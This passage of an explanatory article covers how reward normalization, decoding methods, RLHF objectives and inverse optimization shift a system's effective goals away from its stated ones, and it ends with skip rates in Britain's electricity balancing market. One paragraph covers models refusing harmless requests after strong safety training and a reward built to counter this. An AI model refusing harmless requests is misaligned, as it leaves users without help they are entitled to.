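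Dividing by a fixed constant is equivalent to skipping the division and changing the step size. In tool calling, training without the division was followed by the loss of the correct format, while in driving it improved safety. These results are consistent if dividing by each group's standard deviation mainly strengthens rewards that vary little within the group. Those were the format reward in tool calling, which the model needed to learn, and the rewards for comfort, speed and progress in driving, which the developers ranked below safety.

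Separate normalization is open to the same objection, because it also divides by standard deviations that vary from group to group. Fixed scales avoid this but require measurements in advance, which Ichihara and colleagues warn can differ between kinds of text and make training unstable. *ORPG* (2026) similarly calibrates helpfulness and safety scores with fixed statistics from a separate dataset, then divides both by a shared scale.

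### Rewards close to their maximum

A reward can keep influencing training after the model has almost mastered it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalize rewards separately and then reduce the weight on those that are close to their maximum. If s is the average reward in the current batch, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible reward and 1 the highest, the adjusted weight is

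w × (1 − s)^γ

The developer chooses γ, and at γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO. If γ is 0.75 and the average rewards are 0.95 for length and 0.40 for correctness, length keeps about 11 percent of its stated weight and correctness keeps 68 percent. The weight on length relative to correctness is then less than a sixth of what the developer stated.

This can change whether training encourages or discourages an answer. For example, a short wrong answer might have a normalized advantage of 2 for length and −1 for correctness. At equal stated weights, GDPO gives it a total of 1, which makes it more likely. The adjusted total is 2 × 0.05^γ − 0.60^γ, which is negative for any γ above 0.28 and so makes the answer less likely.

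In mathematics tests with two or three rewards, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers broke the length limit in 10 of them. Violations were rare, at 1.7 percent or less. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared several methods of training a reasoning model to give shorter answers. One alternative, SAW, adjusts the weights according to how much each reward varies.

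| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weighting | 49.9% | 856 |

Only saturation-aware weighting ended above the untrained model's accuracy. Its 2.5-point lead over SAW is not much larger than the standard deviation of about 2 points between training runs. Its lead over GDPO is clearer, but its answers were 76 percent longer, so part of the gain comes from giving up some brevity.

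The method deliberately departs from the stated weights, and its effective weights change as the model improves. This makes sense for length, since a model that is brief 95 percent of the time is probably brief enough. It could be dangerous for safety, because if 99 percent of answers were safe, the formula with γ = 0.75 would cut the safety reward to about 3 percent of its stated weight, even though the remaining 1 percent might matter most. Wang and colleagues did not test a safety reward, and they note that the method does not guarantee that a model will keep what it has already learned.

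### Safety as one reward among several

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. The rewards covered progress with care tasks, respectful communication and changes in the patient's distress. A separate judge flagged conversations in which the model used coercion or endorsed, permitted or did something unsafe.

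Their method, T²-GRPO, ranks the conversations in a group on each reward separately and adds up the ranks. It gives credit for individual turns as well as whole conversations. Safety is not part of this sum and is instead handled by what the researchers call a veto. If a conversation contains a violation, a fixed negative number replaces its advantage, so good scores on the other rewards cannot make up for the violation.

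| Method | Conversations with violations | Care quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

Normalizing the rewards separately reduced violations, but the veto reduced them much more. Adding only the veto to GDPO lowered care quality by 0.02 points, which Song and colleagues attribute to greater caution, but in the full method the veto did not lower it. Like the conditioned length reward, the veto changes the specification, because under it no amount of good care compensates for a violation. Language models judged both safety and care quality, and the patients were simulated, so the results may not hold for real care.

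A strong emphasis on safety can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a reward that puts safety first for harmful prompts, and one that depends on the lowest of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty for harmless prompts. Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness. Its average is 0.7, which might beat a helpful answer with a few flaws, but its lowest score is 0.1.

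Helpfulness and safety do not always conflict in training. When *GD²PO* (2026) trained models on separate rewards for the two, the scores tended to rise together.

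## Sampling and search in language models

Training sets a language model's probabilities, and a procedure called decoding then turns them into text. Decoding usually works one token at a time or compares only a few complete answers, so an answer's chance of appearing can differ widely from what the model's probabilities and the developer's settings seem to imply.

### Temperature and truncation

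Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A program that samples each token according to these probabilities therefore produces each answer with the probability the model assigns to it.

Developers usually adjust the probabilities before sampling. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier tokens. At zero, the program always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, removes the others and rescales. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 removes only the last.

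Both settings favour the majority's preference. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer apples to oranges, and a model recommends apples with probability 0.7, where each fruit's name is a single token. The table shows how often the model recommends apples at different temperatures.

| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 70% | 84% | 97% | 100% |

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7 would also remove oranges. This sharpening is often useful for factual questions because it suppresses unlikely answers that are probably wrong. But if the developer wants recommendations that reflect the range of people's tastes, sharpening underrepresents minority tastes.

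### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, but it does not always make likely answers more likely. Suppose an answer can start with A, which has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, or with B, which has probability 0.4 and one continuation. Each answer that starts with A has probability 0.06, so the most likely answer is the one that starts with B, with probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. The table compares squaring them token by token with squaring the probabilities of whole answers.

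| Opening | Model | Token by token | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| B | 40% | 31% | 82% |

Squaring the probabilities token by token gives A a probability of 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 percent. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives A's ten answers a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and B's one answer a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so A's probability is 18 percent.

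To sharpen whole answers while writing one token at a time, a program must multiply each token's sharpened probability by a second factor, which depends on how concentrated the probability is among that token's possible continuations. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits this decomposition to Ji and colleagues. Ordinary temperature sampling omits the second factor, which here is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

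Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, trace the difference to local normalization, the rescaling at every step that makes the adjusted probabilities sum to 1. They also work out the objective that each common decoding method maximizes. For temperature sampling, let α = 1/T, let p(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and let Zₜ be the sum of the powered probabilities at step t before rescaling. The chance of producing y is then

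p(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Sampling from this distribution maximizes the average of

α log p(y) − (log Z₁ + log Z₂ + … + log Zₙ)

plus the entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. Sharpening whole answers maximizes the same objective without the Z terms. Below a temperature of 1, Z is small when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the extra terms give a bonus to answers that pass through points where the model is uncertain. In the example, Z is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, which makes each of A's answers ten times likelier relative to B's than whole-answer sharpening would.

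Top-p sampling has a similar side effect, because it divides by the probability it keeps at each step. If it keeps 90 percent at each of 50 steps for one text and 100 percent at every step for another, the first text's probability rises almost 200-fold relative to the second's.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, built a sampler for sharpened whole answers. Calculating the distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, so they approximate it:

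1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on.
3. Keep the new version or return to the old one at random. The odds depend on the two versions' sharpened probabilities and on how likely each was to be proposed.
4. After ten rewrites, go on to the next block.

With enough rewrites, the results would follow the sharpened distribution. The table shows the percentage of problems that a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved using α = 4 (a temperature of 0.25). MATH500 tests competition mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests science. The last row gives the results after training with GRPO on mathematics problems.

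| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Token by token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary low-temperature sampling. Sharpening whole answers added another four to six points but required about nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster than this method and was at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons.

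Other experiments found little or no benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder AIME problems. The method solved 13.8 percent of the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3 percent for greedy decoding, and 10.0 percent of the 2022–2024 problems, compared with 11.1 percent for greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* compared top-p and a similar method, top-k, with versions that normalize over whole texts. The whole-text versions did worse in most settings.

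These results are less surprising if the model's probabilities are an imperfect guide to quality. Once a text starts repeating itself, each further repetition is easy to predict, so a repetitive answer can have a high probability. A method that follows the probabilities of whole answers more closely may therefore produce more repetitive text. Removing the distortion that local normalization introduces into the model's distribution does not guarantee better text.

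### Forced formats

Programs that pass a model's output to other software often require a fixed format, such as an entry from a list. The usual method, constrained decoding, checks at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to label patients' complaints as either "Asthma" or "Other". For one patient, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to starting with "A" and 0.1 to "Other". After "A", it would almost always continue to "Anxiety", which is not a permitted label, and would continue to "Asthma" only 1 percent of the time. Masking permits "A" because a valid label starts with it, then blocks everything except "Asthma". The clinic would therefore record "Asthma" for this patient 90 percent of the time.

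Before masking, the model gives "Asthma" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Other" a probability of 0.1, so "Asthma" should make up 0.009/0.109, or about 8 percent, of valid outputs. Masking makes this less likely label the more common one, even though every output has the right format.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given point, would produce a valid output. The correct probability of the next token is

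(model's probability) × (h after the token) / (h before the token)

For "A", this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, which again gives 8 percent. In general, h depends on every possible continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes calculating it exactly as generally impractical. A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This gives the right shares, but getting one valid label in the example would take about nine attempts on average, and strict formats can require far more.

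Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that masking distorts the model's distribution. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the algorithm they proposed, ASAp, which estimates h from previous attempts. ASAp initially assumes that every permitted opening will lead to a valid output, then lowers its estimates as it encounters blocked continuations. In the clinic example, one attempt that starts with "A" would be enough to find that only 1 percent of the continuations are valid, and the next attempt would choose "A" with 8 percent probability. Longer formats need many more attempts.

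*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy. When the model is about to break the format, masking goes back only to the point just before the error, while ASAp restarts the answer. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model was uncertain. This takes less time than ASAp and distorts the distribution less than masking.

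Masking does not always favour the majority. In an example that *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) adapts from Park and colleagues, a model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The format permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so all 17 should be equally common. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the format then forces the remaining digits to be 0. As a result, 00000 appears in half of the outputs and each of the other strings in about 3 percent. Masking favours outputs with a likely opening that the model would rarely follow with a valid ending, regardless of their content.

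*GrammarRL* keeps the masking and trains the model on the masked outputs, rewarding the good ones. The model can learn to avoid openings that lead to poor endings. This also changes the goal, because the model learns to earn the reward and may move away from the relative probabilities it originally gave valid outputs.

### Beam search and the empty translation

Before large language models, most machine translation systems tried to find the single most probable translation. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations, extends each by one token, keeps the best results and repeats. Beam search is a heuristic because it can miss the most probable translation by discarding its opening.

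In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search and found that beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences they tested. But the exact search often returned an empty translation, because the model gave it a higher probability than any translation with words in it.

Longer texts have lower probabilities because each token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. If the model gives a 2 percent probability to stopping at once, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step because several words are more likely than stopping. A wide enough beam keeps it, and it wins the final comparison. The survey *Neural Machine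 Translation* (2019) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. In one English–German system, quality was highest when the beam kept ten partial translations, and with wider beams the output became too short.

Beam search therefore did better than exact search because it did not fully optimize the stated objective. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, suggest that it in effect optimizes a different one:

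log p(y) − λ × (unevenness of y)

Unevenness measures how much surprisal varies over the text, and λ is its weight. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. An empty translation has one very surprising step, while a good translation usually has many mildly surprising ones. Psycholinguists have proposed that people also prefer to spread information evenly. As evidence, *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) cites a strong relationship between even surprisal and translation quality, but it treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

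If Meister and colleagues are right, the optimizer added a preference that the specification lacked. The empty translations came from the specification, or from the model's poor probability estimates, and search errors kept the optimizer from finding them. A developer who tried to fix the search errors by searching more thoroughly would have made the translations worse.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N complete answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is a weighted sum of several goals, the program applies the stated weights exactly to the answers it has drawn. Any distortion of the weights comes from which answers the model produces.

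Suppose an answer scores higher than a share u of the answers the model might give, and no two answers tie. Best-of-N multiplies its probability by

N × u^(N−1)

because any of the N draws could produce the answer, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. With 16 draws, the best possible answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The usual measure of how far this moves the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over the new answers. Averaging the logarithm of the formula above gives

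KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.8 for 16 draws and 4.5 for 256. The distance grows slowly while the computation required grows in proportion to N, so best-of-N usually stays fairly close to the original model. This limits the damage if the scores are unreliable, but with more draws the highest score is more likely to be an overestimate, as with the assets in the portfolio example.

It also means that best-of-N is unlikely to return an answer the model rarely produces unless N is large. Of the two options for answering questions about customer records, A is more helpful and B protects privacy better. B is better at equal weights, but suppose the model writes B only 1 percent of the time and A otherwise. With 16 draws, there is an 85 percent chance that none of them is B. The program then returns A, even if privacy gets all the weight. It would need 299 draws to have a 95 percent chance of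 including B.

The same limit can widen differences between groups. Suppose a model gives a good answer 50 percent of the time in English but only 2 percent of the time in a less common language. In both languages, the program draws 16 answers and picks a good one if there is one. English speakers then almost always get a good answer, while speakers of the other language get one 28 percent of the time, so the gap grows from 48 to 72 percentage points.

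Actual models often fail to produce any acceptable answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the model solved 10 percent of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt and 30 percent in at least one of 16 attempts, so even a perfect scorer could not have raised the best-of-16 result above 30 percent. A variant of Karan and Du's method that sharpened only selected parts of each answer lowered this ceiling to 24 percent and hardly changed the success rate on a single attempt.

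Sharpening does not always reduce variety this much. Karan and Du found that, with many attempts at each MATH500 problem, their sampler solved as many problems as the original model, while the GRPO-trained model's gains from extra attempts levelled off. A developer who plans to select among several answers therefore has to consider how training and sampling affect the answers' variety as well as their average quality.

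### Speculative decoding and unequal speed

Some decoding methods affect groups differently without changing what the model writes. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the large model did.

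Suppose the next token is "yes" or "no". The drafter gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the large model gives it 0.6. The program accepts a proposed "yes" 75 percent of the time, so it writes "yes" in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of cases and "no" in the other 40 percent. Overall, it accepts 80 percent of the proposals. The output probabilities match the large model's, so the drafter affects only the speed.

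Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, found that acceptance rates differ between languages. With two sizes of GPT-2, the program accepted 62.5 percent of proposed tokens in English and 54.5 percent in Japanese. If a is the acceptance rate, k the number of tokens proposed at a time, and c the drafter's running time as a fraction of the large model's, then

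speedup = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a)(1 + kc))

If the drafter makes four proposals at a time and takes a tenth as long as the large model, generation would be 1.72 times as fast as normal for English text and 1.49 times as fast for Japanese. Sandler and colleagues found larger gaps when they used two Qwen2.5 models on a set of mathematics problems in many languages. The speedup for Telugu was 60 percent lower than for English, and the gap between English and Japanese was as large as 65 percent.

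Languages with lower acceptance rates also tended to have less accurate answers. The large model would give the same distribution of answers without a drafter, so speculative decoding did not cause the inaccuracy. Speakers of these languages get slower and less accurate answers, and changing the drafter can fix only the difference in speed.

Sandler and colleagues retrained the drafter, giving more weight to languages where its predictions were further from the large model's. In tests with five languages and five pairs of models, the variance of acceptance rates fell by 20 percent on average. The content stayed the same because the large model did not change. Changing the temperature also affected acceptance rates, but it made the text worse and brought no practical gain in fairness.

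Unequal speed can still lead to unequal content if a service limits the time for each answer, because answers in slower languages will be shorter. The guarantee covers only the distribution the program is set to reproduce. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' finding to speculative decoding with a required format. If the clinic in the earlier example used masking, adding a drafter would produce answers faster, but 90 percent of them would still be "Asthma".

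### Majorities favoured by the training objective

A model may also favour majority views before decoding. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models often assign more than 99 percent of the probability to the dominant opinion. This figure describes the model's own probabilities, so a low temperature cannot explain it.

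Xiao and colleagues trace such results to the objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to maximize the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. With exact optimization, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

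(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y. In the standard reward model, their rewards then differ by log(51/49), or 0.04. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model's preference depends on β.

| β | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X | 51% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used KL coefficient. At that setting, an option with a bare majority of the weight gets almost all the probability, even if the reward model is perfect and the optimizer makes no error.

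A larger β does not solve the problem if the starting model is already biased toward some answers. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, but the starting model gives X only a 10 percent probability and Y the other 90 percent. With β = 1, the trained model gives X a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or 14 percent, and Y 86 percent, even though most people prefer X. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the starting model gives an answer almost no probability and training leaves it near zero.

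These results are the exact optimum, so more thorough optimization would not help. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it. They assume that a model should give answers in proportion to people's preferences. This is reasonable when a restaurant chain wants to know what its customers like, but a user who asks for the best answer may not want one that 49 percent of people prefer. The RLHF objective does not reward proportional answers, so a developer who wants them has to change the objective.

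Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, which makes the optimal shares match people's preferences. Rewarding variety across every possible text would also encourage nonsense, so they apply the term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. At another setting, the mismatch fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average answer grew from 131 to 256 tokens.

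The measure of mismatch can mislead because it compares the probabilities of two particular texts. The starting model often gives one of them almost all of their combined probability, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because longer texts have much lower probabilities. A model can express the same opinion in many ways, so a tiny probability for one text does not show that the model would rarely express that opinion.

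GX-Chen and colleagues consider the case where several answers are equally good, such as when a program gives a reward of 1 to any correct solution. The factor e^(reward/β) is then the same for all of these answers, so the optimum keeps their proportions from the starting model for any β. The objective preserves any imbalance between correct answers but does not increase it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result.

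In their experiment, however, training increased it. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model to produce either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers in all but one of the runs. That answer was usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The objective explains a preference for 1 but not the disappearance of 2, and in the runs that ended on 2, the model moved away from the answer it had favoured at the start. So despite the paper's title, some of the collapse must have come from the optimizer.

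A likely cause is that gradient-based training strengthens common answers faster. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, without the KL penalty, the objective depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, not on how the model divides it among correct answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.2. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable score, the gradient raises an answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The first answer's score rises by 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12 and the second's by 0.04, so the gap between them widens although both are correct. Chance adds to this effect, because an answer that does not appear in a batch of samples gets no direct reinforcement.

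*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. The two explanations are partly compatible. Many ways of dividing the probability give the same average reward, and the training procedure determines which one results, much as a solver chooses among equally good kidney exchange plans.

GX-Chen and colleagues address this by giving rarer correct answers a slightly higher reward. If the starting model outputs 1 nine times as often as 2, the extra reward for 2 is β × log 9, which is only 0.022 when β is 0.01. This makes an even split the unique optimum. Many of the runs trained this way produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format.

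## Inferring effective weights from decisions

An auditor who cannot inspect an optimizer can still record its decisions and work out which weights would justify them. With enough decisions, the auditor can narrow these weights to a small range, but cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the weights come from the optimizer's objective or from the way it searches. To find out, the auditor also needs to know the stated objective and which options were available.

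### Inverse optimization

Inverse optimization is the search for an objective that would make given decisions optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews its methods and uses, which include estimating drivers' route preferences and the goals behind medical treatments.

Suppose a system with a weighted objective chooses option s. For s to be the best choice, the weights must satisfy

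w₁(u₁(s) − u₁(t)) + … + wₘ(uₘ(s) − uₘ(t)) ≥ 0

for every other available option t. Each rejected option therefore gives one inequality. The auditor also requires the weights to sum to 1, because weights of zero would justify any decision. The effective weights are those that satisfy all the inequalities.

The table shows three choices by the system that answers questions about customer records, with each option's helpfulness and privacy scores. As before, w is the weight on helpfulness. In the first choice, the system picked A over B.

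| Choice | Chosen option | Rejected option | Weights that justify the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.7 | w at least 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.3 | w at most 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 | w at most 0.50 |

The first two choices together put w between 0.67 and 0.75, which excludes a stated weight of 0.5. A choice gives no information about w when the chosen option scores higher on both goals, because any weights would justify it.

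Real problems often have too many rejected options to list. When the objective and constraints are linear and the decisions can take any value, the search for the weights can itself be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For problems with yes-or-no decisions, Chan and colleagues describe a method that collects the inequalities as it needs them. An auditor could use it as follows:

1. Find the weights closest to the stated ones that satisfy the inequalities collected so far.
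2. Find the best option under those weights.
3. If that option beats the observed decision, add the corresponding inequality and return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

If the method ends with the stated weights unchanged, the decision was optimal. The second step requires solving the original problem exactly, possibly many times. The audited system may have used an approximation because it had no time to find an exact solution, so the auditor usually needs more computing time than the system had. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that for many kinds of problem, searching for better options near the observed decision may be enough.

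### Noisy and inconsistent choices

No weight satisfies all three inequalities in the table. The system may have made a mistake, the scores may be wrong, or the system may not apply the same weights each time. Researchers then look for the weights that fit best. One common measure of fit is the value lost, which is how much higher the best option scores than the chosen one under the candidate weights.

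At w = 0.5, only the first choice loses value (0.10), and at w = 0.67, only the third does (0.07). By this measure, 0.67 is the best fit. But each weight leaves one choice unexplained, so an auditor who counted mistakes would find that the stated weight fits equally well. Three choices are too few to distinguish a different weight from a single error.

Chan and colleagues also describe a measure based on the distance between the observed decision and the nearest optimal one. Under certain conditions, estimates that minimize this distance provably approach the best possible fit as the number of decisions grows, but computing them is NP-hard in general. Minimizing the value lost has no such statistical guarantee but is often much easier to compute.

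Fitting a weight to many decisions can help distinguish arbitrary errors from systematic ones. Of the two optimizers compared earlier, the first returned B 80 times and A 20 times. The weight that best fits its decisions is exactly 2/3, at which none of them loses any value. The second returned A and D 10 times each, and every weight from 1/3 to 2/3 fits its decisions equally well. Its errors offset each other, so they are no reason to doubt the stated weight of 0.5. But the fit does not show how common a systematic error is, since the fitted weight for the first optimizer would still have been 2/3 if it had returned A only once.

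### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Weights that fit an agent's decisions perfectly can still have more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it pursues it. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes.

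In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. At least two explanations fit:

- Alice wants money. She judges Bob's hand by the odds and expects to win.
- Alice wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot. She judges his hand by his confidence and expects to lose.

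The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice acts rationally in both cases, given what she believes about Bob's cards.

In practice, observers can settle the question by watching Alice in other situations, such as a hand where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works for people, but only because observers already assume a great deal about how people think. Their theorem shows that even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into that behaviour. To prove this, they choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

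Such a planner seems contrived, but preferring simpler explanations may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are close to this minimum length.

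| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | Zero for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |

In the first explanation, the agent wants nothing. In the second, it never makes a mistake, and in the third, it always does the worst thing possible by its own standards. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results assume a reasonable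 programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that do not come from observation. A written objective can supply such an assumption. If a system delivers A instead of B, it may have a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and search perfectly, or a weight of 0.5 and stop searching too soon. If its developers can show that the program uses a weight of 0.5, they can rule out the first explanation.

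The auditor still has to check that the program received correct scores and that no rule excluded B. To find out whether changing the weights would correct the result, the auditor would also have to run experiments on the optimizer, because it may handle the new objective differently.

### Batteries in the British electricity grid

Britain's electricity market shows how hard such an audit can be even when the objective is public. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand minute by minute, mainly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Owners of power plants and batteries submit offers to increase output and bids to reduce it, each with a price. The control room should accept the cheapest ones that meet the need. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction to one unit when the control room could have used a cheaper alternative.

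Each skip gives an inequality of the kind used in inverse optimization. If the control room accepts an offer at £110 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and skips one at £50, its choice makes sense only if something else about the first unit is worth at least £60 per MWh. That might be a real advantage, such as a location where the network needs power, or the ability to run for more hours than a battery can.

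In July 2023, the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body, complained in an open letter about an average skip rate of 80 percent for large batteries between November 2022 and May 2023. According to Energy-Storage.news (2023), the network estimated that this cost consumers about £150 million. It blamed outdated software and manual processes, which it said led the control room to favour larger, more expensive fossil fuel plants.

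This explanation is plausible because replacing one 500-megawatt gas plant with 50-megawatt batteries takes ten instructions instead of one, so engineers with limited time would tend to choose the gas plant even if nobody had decided that gas should count for more. The *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), which the operator commissioned from the consultancy LCP Delta, notes that the operator had recognized that its systems were poorly suited to using many small units in place of a large one.

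### Defining the skip rate

The same decisions can produce different skip rates, depending on the method. Suppose there are seven offers of 1 MWh each, at £50, £60, £70, £80, £90, £100 and £110, and the control room accepts those at £60, £70, £80 and £110. LCP Delta's first method, which resembled the industry's, counts every offer cheaper than the most expensive one accepted. The control room skipped three of these six offers, so the skip rate is 50 percent. LCP Delta's second method uses the cheapest offers that would supply the same 4 MWh, which are the four from £50 to £80. The control room skipped one of these, so the rate is 25 percent.

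NESO adopted the second method and applies it to every five-minute period. It publishes two versions:

All Balancing Mechanism skip rate = skipped volume / all accepted volume

Post System Action skip rate = skipped volume / volume accepted to balance supply and demand

The second rate leaves out actions taken to keep the network secure, such as relieving an overloaded line. If the control room skips 10 MWh and accepts 100 MWh, of which 40 MWh are for network security, the first rate is 10 percent and the second is 17 percent.

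Before calculating either rate, NESO removes options that the control room could not have used. Its *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out the stages of this removal, each of which keeps all earlier exclusions.

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Compares all units on price alone |
| 1 | Removes offers from wind farms |
| 2 | Removes units that need very long notice or would worsen a network constraint, and separates out actions that relieved a constraint |
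| 3 | Separates out other actions that the control room marked as taken for network reasons |
| 4 | Removes options that would reverse an instruction already given |
| 5 | Removes idle units that cannot start or stop within about half an hour, and pumped storage that would have to switch directly between pumping and generating |

These exclusions greatly affect the measured skip rate. Under LCP Delta's similar stages, the rate for offers from all technologies in 2023 was 71 percent at stage 1 and 48 percent at stage 5.

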